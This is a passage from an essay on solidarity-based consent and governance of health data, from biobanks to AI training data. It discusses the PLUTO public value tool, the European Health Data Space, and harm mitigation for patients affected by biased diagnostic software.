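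Wiertz and Boldt don't think any consent model is best everywhere. They think consent can be less specific where data protection is better, laws against discrimination are stronger and the public trusts health care more. By the same reasoning, a working harm mitigation fund would support the case for broad consent, since participants who were harmed could seek help from it. But the fund wouldn't help someone who objects to a study's purpose.

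### Is joining a biobank an act of solidarity?

Carolyn Neuhaus raises a more basic objection in a 2020 essay in *For “All of Us”?*, a Hastings Center special report on genomics. She denies that taking part in genomics research expresses solidarity. For her, solidarity means recognising that others, like us, are vulnerable to injustice, and helping to build, reform and take part in institutions that enable them to flourish. Giving data to researchers may be good, but she thinks solidarity requires much more.

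The dispute is partly about what "solidarity" means. By Prainsack and Buyx's definition, a donor acts in solidarity if she accepts a cost to help people whom she sees as similar in a relevant way. Other scholars soon questioned how people were using the term. Dawson and Verweij (2012) called solidarity "a moral concept in need of clarification" in the title of an article, and Dawson and Jennings (2012) offered their own account in *The place of solidarity in public health ethics*. Prainsack and Buyx later revised their definition in response to colleagues' comments and what they had learned by applying it.

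*The All of Us Research Program's Social Media Outreach to Underrepresented Populations*, an article on recruitment to a large American research programme, compares rival accounts of solidarity. Dawson and Jennings centre solidarity on injustice and describe it as "standing up beside" someone. O'Neill argues that basing solidarity on sameness may exclude people who seem different, and bases it on a shared goal instead, such as better health care. O'Neill's version would suit a general biobank rather well, because volunteers could share the goal without feeling they had much else in common.

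Neuhaus defines solidarity more strictly than everyday usage does, but her objection is a useful reminder that solidarity involves more than signing a consent form. *From equity to solidarity*, an article on justice in genomics, similarly argues that institutions should support the help people already give one another and not exploit it. Prainsack and Buyx can partly answer these concerns, since they want a biobank to put health needs ahead of profit and to help anyone who is harmed. A biobank that adopted the open-ended consent without the fund could not give the same answer.

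### What people accept, and why they accept it

Surveys offer a fair amount of support for Prainsack and Buyx's view of what people will accept. In their 2011 report, they cite Simon and colleagues (2011), who ran a survey and focus groups with almost 800 respondents in the United States. Many respondents wanted an active, informed choice when a biobank first approached them, but were then prepared to consent broadly and give up further choices. This is very close to the participation agreement, although Prainsack and Buyx don't report what proportion of respondents held this view.

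In a German study that Wiertz summarises, Köngeter and colleagues (2022) asked cancer patients about research on their clinical data. The vast majority were willing to support it if security was high and the researchers met some other conditions. They found both broad consent and use by default with an opt-out more acceptable than specific consent. Köngeter and colleagues noted that cancer patients may be more willing than other patients to support such research. They didn't ask about tiered consent, so their result counts against specific consent but not against Wiertz's proposal.

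Prainsack and Buyx cite a result from TwinsUK, where only about 1% of volunteers withheld consent to a new use of their data. These people already belonged to the study and were probably more willing than most. They were also answering a specific request, so their answers show that they accepted the new use, but not that they would have been happy for the researchers to go ahead without asking.

In *Patients’ knowledge, preferences, and perspectives about data protection and data control*, Lalova-Spinks, Saesen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 patients, carers and members of patient organisations in 28 European countries between December 2022 and March 2023. They found a slight preference in the other direction, with respondents rating tools for individual control marginally above collective ones. Respondents were also more willing to share data with data altruism organisations, which collect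 data that people donate for the public good, if patient representatives would help make the decisions. They were unusually well informed, since 64% had taken courses on medicines development, clinical research or patient engagement. The result suggests that such people want some control themselves and would also trust others to exercise some for them.

Averages can hide differences between groups. Wiertz and Boldt cite studies in which willingness to share data and consent broadly differed between black and white people, men and women, and rich and poor. If a biobank offers only broad consent and a distrustful minority stays away, its research may be less useful to that minority. Fairness is therefore a reason to offer narrower options, though long forms and websites can also deter people.

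Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't show that people agree out of solidarity. A cancer patient might sign a broad consent form because she wants to help other patients, but she might also trust her hospital, hope for a better treatment herself, or want fewer letters. Prainsack and Buyx acknowledge this in their summary of the proposal for the Progress Educational Trust, where they describe people's willingness to accept costs, based on a perception of sameness, as an assumption.

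Interviews are better evidence of motive. In *Qualitative study on ethics in paediatric Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) research*, Turkish parents and other guardians explained why they had let children take part in research that would not directly benefit them. Nearly all said their main reason was an urge to help, and one mentioned having a daughter with the disease. This comes close to Prainsack and Buyx's definition of solidarity. However, the researchers chose the label "solidarity" themselves, and the guardians were accepting burdens partly on behalf of their children.

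Weiss, Hashiloni-Dolev and colleagues (2025), in *It has to somehow permeate to the public*, describe an earlier study in which biobank donors in Israel expressed low trust in the state, their health insurers and drug companies. Many expected nothing in return, and donors often acknowledged that nobody could really protect their privacy. They gave anyway, to advance science and public health. This supports the premise that people will accept burdens to help others, but the donors' low trust reflects poorly on the institutions they gave to.

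For the 2025 study, Weiss and colleagues interviewed 15 experts about Israel's national biobank, which opened in 2023 without published rules for sharing its benefits. They warn that the biobank could misappropriate donors' solidarity if it mainly increases company profits. A donor who "hopes for the common good" may therefore trust the biobank more than is justified.

People who think in terms of solidarity may also expect more from researchers. In *Do solidarity and reciprocity obligations compel African researchers to feedback individual genetic results in genomics research?*, adolescents and parents in a study of HIV and tuberculosis in Botswana saw themselves and the researchers as a team. Almost all of them thought that giving people their individual genetic results would show appreciation for their contribution. Prainsack and Buyx would have participants give up most such results to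 save money, and count this as one of the costs of solidarity. The participants in Botswana might well have thought that researchers who withheld the results were failing to show solidarity.

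## What does the approach offer for data used to train AI?

Prainsack and Buyx designed their proposal for people who volunteer for a biobank, but most people whose data go into an AI system did not volunteer. The proposal so had to change a good deal before anyone could apply it to AI, and the first step was to extend it from biobanks to all data.

### From biobanks to all data

In 2016 Prainsack and Buyx proposed judging each use of data by whether it is in the public interest, whatever the type of data. A use passes the test if it will plausibly bring clear benefits to many patients, to society or to future generations, and if no person or group will suffer significant harm. The case is stronger if the benefits are likely to reach underprivileged people, who start with less and so have more to gain. For example, a hospital could pass by analysing its records to find out what patients who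 recover quickly from an operation have in common, while a company that used the same records for targeted marketing would fail.

Prainsack (2021), in *Solidarity-based data governance*, called for collective responsibility, oversight and ownership of data alongside individual control. A year later, Prainsack and colleagues set out three pillars of "data solidarity" in their white paper. Governments should support uses of data with high public value, prevent harm and help the people who suffer it anyway, and make sure that some of the profit companies earn from data returns to the public. Public value here means the benefit that a particular use brings to people, weighed against its risks. The white paper sorts uses into four categories:

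| Public benefit | Risk | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Acceptable | Support it with public money or lighter rules | A hospital reuses old urine samples, with identities removed, for disease research |
| Low | Low | Allow it, but return part of any profit to the public | A clothing company tailors advertisements to customers' tastes |
| High | Too high | Stop it unless the risk can be reduced | A transport company tracks passengers closely to plan its trains, and might also raise fares at busy times |
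| Low | Too high | Ban it, with heavy fines | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hateful content more active |

This is an improvement on the 2016 test, which a use could only pass or fail. Tailored clothing advertisements bring the public little benefit but also do little harm, so the white paper would allow them for a price. It also says that a valuable but risky use would move into the same category as these advertisements once its risk had been reduced. This must be a slip, since making a project safer doesn't remove its benefits. People harmed by any of the four kinds of use could turn to a harm mitigation body.

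### Scoring an AI company

PLUTO, the Public Value Assessment Tool, is a free online questionnaire that applies this scheme to a project. It has 25 questions about who is using the data, who will benefit, what could go wrong and what safeguards exist. Most answers raise or lower a benefit score or a risk score. The tool rescales both scores to run from −1 to 1 and uses them to place the project in one of the four categories. In her slides, Prainsack describes three zones: facilitate, mitigate or share, and prohibit. The middle zone covers valuable but risky projects, which have to become safer, and harmless but merely profitable ones, which have to pay.

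In *PLUTO*, Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) tried the tool on an invented company, Diagnosys AI. The company wants to use X-rays and CT scans from a public hospital network to improve diagnostic software, which it will sell. The scans carry codes in place of names, but someone might still link them back to patients. Critics have found the company's AI slightly less accurate for some groups, and patients can complain only through the hospital.

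The University of Vienna publishes the points for most answers, so readers can see where Diagnosys AI does badly. It gets 5 risk points because the project puts protected groups at elevated risk, 4 because it has described no steps to prevent misuse, and 3 because the hospitals couldn't stop using the software at once. It gets 2 more for telling the public nothing about the risks and another 2 for failing to monitor harm. On the benefit side, it loses 2 points because the project isn't meant to help people in poorer countries. It also gets no points for being a private company, whereas an organisation committed to the public good would get 1. Koesten and colleagues wrote the case as an example of high risk and low benefit, which means the law should forbid the project.

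That is a harsh result for software that might help doctors read scans. If the hospital network trained the same model and gave it away, the model would score better, and to some extent it should, because more people would benefit. But part of the difference would come from who the developer was. The questionnaire only withholds points for a commercial motive, whereas Koesten and colleagues' written definition of public value requires a use to be "primarily motivated by an intention to benefit society". Many AI companies would struggle to meet that condition, however useful their products were.

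Adding up points also lets unrelated measures offset a risk to one group. The definition seems to rule this out, since it says a use has public value only if no group is likely to suffer significant and undue harm. In the questionnaire, however, extensive measures to protect the environment take 5 points off the risk score, as many as an elevated risk to protected groups adds. Diagnosys AI could also lower its score by 4 points by announcing the risks before it started and by another 4 by monitoring harm, without making its software more accurate for the patients it serves badly. Some of this is intentional, since the published explanation says that good safeguards may offset risks, and monitoring might well lead the company to fix the software. But the questionnaire should probably treat an elevated risk to a protected group as a separate test that a project has to pass.

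Koesten and colleagues asked 12 people without specialist knowledge to assess Diagnosys AI, and all could explain the result. One liked that the person using the tool "does not have to make any ethics judgments". This is too optimistic, because someone still has to decide whether a risk is moderate or high, and the company will usually know most about it. The points are public, so a company could pick its answers to get the result it wants. Koesten and colleagues rely on good faith because nothing currently depends on the score, and they say a regulator who adopted PLUTO would need a way to audit the answers. El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues also warn on the tool's home page, *PLUTO* (2023), that nobody should use the tool as the sole basis for a decision.

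Real cases can be harder to classify than invented ones. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it would work with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust on an app to help doctors manage acute kidney injury. According to the white paper, DeepMind received millions of patient records for this purpose alone. Critics worried that it might use the records to train other models, or that Google might link them to its own products. Prainsack and colleagues considered the case in 2022 but did not assign it to a category, saying it needed a more detailed assessment. Much of that assessment would concern what the company might do later, which is difficult to establish with a questionnaire about its present plans.

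### What Prainsack and her co-authors say about AI

Prainsack has explicitly applied the approach to AI since at least 2024. In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (2024), she and Nikolaus Forgó, one of her co-authors on the white paper, criticise the European Union's AI Act for considering risks but ignoring benefits. They think this could hold back useful technology and still fail to protect the public. A policy brief she co-wrote for T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks advising the G20 governments, recommends developing the rules for data and AI together. Governments would judge AI by the public value of its uses, starting with health care, and ban practices such as surveillance advertising.

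In their 2025 article on PLUTO, Seliem El-Sayed, Ilona Kickbusch and Prainsack briefly discuss large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They cite the concern that developers often train these models on text scraped from the internet, while the benefits go mainly to English speakers in the United States and Britain and to people in richer countries generally.

Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues (2026) apply the approach most directly in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, an article about ChatGPT Health that Prainsack co-wrote. They argue that companies with language models are trying to gather people's health data in one place while leaving each user to work out what the answers mean. They recommend PLUTO for deciding which uses to support or prohibit. They also want accessible remedies, including harm mitigation bodies, and a share of the commercial gains for the public. Most of this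 concerns the data people give a chatbot and the advice they get back, and only part of it concerns how a company trained the model.

Buyx did not co-write any of these works on AI, so they are better evidence of how Prainsack's thinking has developed than of a position the two share.

Other researchers have borrowed the term "data solidarity" and sometimes changed its meaning. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, an article on using AI to track infections in hospitals, adopts three pillars of data solidarity but would prohibit purely commercial exploitation of hospital data. Prainsack and colleagues would allow this if the risk were low and the company returned some of its profit. In *From Big to Democratic Data*, Bunz and Vrikki argue that the rise of AI calls for "data solidarity", using patient data sets in machine learning as their case study.

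### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than a patient's own care, are due to apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a public body for a permit to use health records. Permitted purposes include health research that aims to benefit patients or other users, and the regulation expressly counts training and testing algorithms as part of such research. It forbids using the data for advertising, for developing harmful products such as tobacco, and for decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums.

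Patients don't have to agree in advance. They can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for some important public purposes. The regulation requires less consent than Prainsack and Buyx did, since a biobank participant reads and signs an agreement. Prainsack and Buyx proposed asking people for permission less often and, in return, helping anyone who was harmed, but the regulation creates no harm mitigation body.

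It does share their interest in what people do with data, because its lists of permitted and forbidden purposes cover how data is used, not just the type of record. But the lists work differently from a public value assessment. Diagnosys AI wants to improve diagnostic software, which is a permitted purpose, so it could quite possibly get a permit for a project that data solidarity would ban.

In an interview with ICT&Health, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack complained that the regulation says very little about how companies will share their gains with the public, and pays too little attention to the unequal power of patients and institutions. She wants every applicant to show how its project serves the public and avoids harm, and citizens to help judge the answer. Companies that profit from analysing health data on a large scale could pay licence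 fees into a fund for public health. She also recommended assessing the public value of every secondary use of health data, using PLUTO as a template. PLUTO could serve as a starting point, but refusing a permit because of a PLUTO score would be a use its developers warn against.

Finland already has a similar permit authority, Findata, which started work in 2020. Prainsack and colleagues approve of its aim of giving researchers one place to apply for health and social data. They object that Findata does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit applicants and that its fees, between €250 and €3,000 when they wrote, could put off researchers with little money. They would prefer valuable, low-risk research to face no cost barrier. Someone else would then have to pay for the permits, and charging companies more seems the obvious solution.

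### How much carries over to training data?

In their biobank proposal, Prainsack and Buyx recognised that nobody can tell people at the start everything their data will be used for, which is also a difficulty with AI. They also assumed that an identifiable institution would hold the data, answer questions and put public health ahead of profit. The later work on data solidarity is more relevant to AI, particularly its treatment of harm to people whose data were never used.

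For example, suppose Diagnosys AI trains its software mostly on scans from white patients, and the software then misses a tumour in a black patient who has never been scanned. She couldn't have protected herself by withholding her data, since the company never had them. The software might have worked better for her if the training set had included more people like her. Data protection law does little to help her because the misuse, if there was any, involved other people's records. A harm mitigation body could consider her case on the basis of a plausible link between the training data and the missed tumour.

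The argument about the limits of individual control also applies to AI training data. According to the University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025), a single health record reveals very little, and data gain their predictive and commercial power when someone compares them across a population. If one patient withdraws from a data set of a million people, the resulting model will be almost the same and can still be used on her. She may have other reasons to refuse, such as privacy or an objection to the purpose, but refusing won't do much to protect her from the model.

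PLUTO assesses specific instances of data use, which is harder to do for a general-purpose model than for a program that reads scans. The same language model might help a nurse translate instructions for a patient and help a fraudster write emails, so its developer can't give one sensible answer about benefits and risks when training begins. Regulators could instead assess each later use, as the T20 Brasil brief suggests by proposing to start with one sector, but by then the developer will already have taken the data.

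People whose data were scraped from the internet also never accepted a burden to help others. OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) reports that widely used data sets such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B came from large-scale scraping, often without explicit consent or payment. A person who posted family photographs for her friends showed no willingness to help train an image generator, so the first premise of the biobank argument fails, and it would be wrong to call this solidarity. For such cases, Prainsack and colleagues argue instead that everyone in a digital society contributes to the value of data and bears some of the risk, so everyone should share in the benefits. This is a reasonable argument for taxing AI companies and helping people who are harmed, but it doesn't show that the scraping was acceptable. The white paper itself says that solidarity can sometimes mean keeping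 data away from powerful corporations.

The approach's treatment of commercial use also needs more work. The 2011 proposal excluded biobanks run chiefly for profit, while data solidarity includes companies and expects them to share their profits. But El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack direct profit sharing particularly at uses with little public value. If a company made a fortune from a cancer test trained on public hospital records, it could argue that the test's high public value entitled the company to support and that advertisers should pay instead. The white paper's broader wording would cover the cancer test, as would the licence fees Prainsack suggested in her interview. The broader version is much better for AI in health care, because the most useful products may also be the most profitable.

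AI training also makes it harder to withdraw data. When someone leaves a biobank, it can destroy her sample and stop using her record. But if a developer has already trained a model on that record, deleting it doesn't remove its influence on the model's numerical settings. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which can be very expensive. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. An opt-out under the European Health Data Space doesn't reverse uses that officials have already permitted, so patients who object to AI training would need to opt out early. PLUTO adds risk points if a project can't be stopped immediately, but it has no separate question about whether one person's data can be removed.

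People whose data trained AI have so far received money mainly through copyright claims. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. The claims concerned how the company had obtained the books, so authors didn't have to show that a model had harmed them. The patient with the missed tumour has suffered serious harm, but she owns no copyright in the scans that trained the software, and its manufacturer may have obtained all of them lawfully. She might be able to sue the hospital or the manufacturer, but she would usually have to prove a mistake or a defect. A harm mitigation body could help her without such proof.
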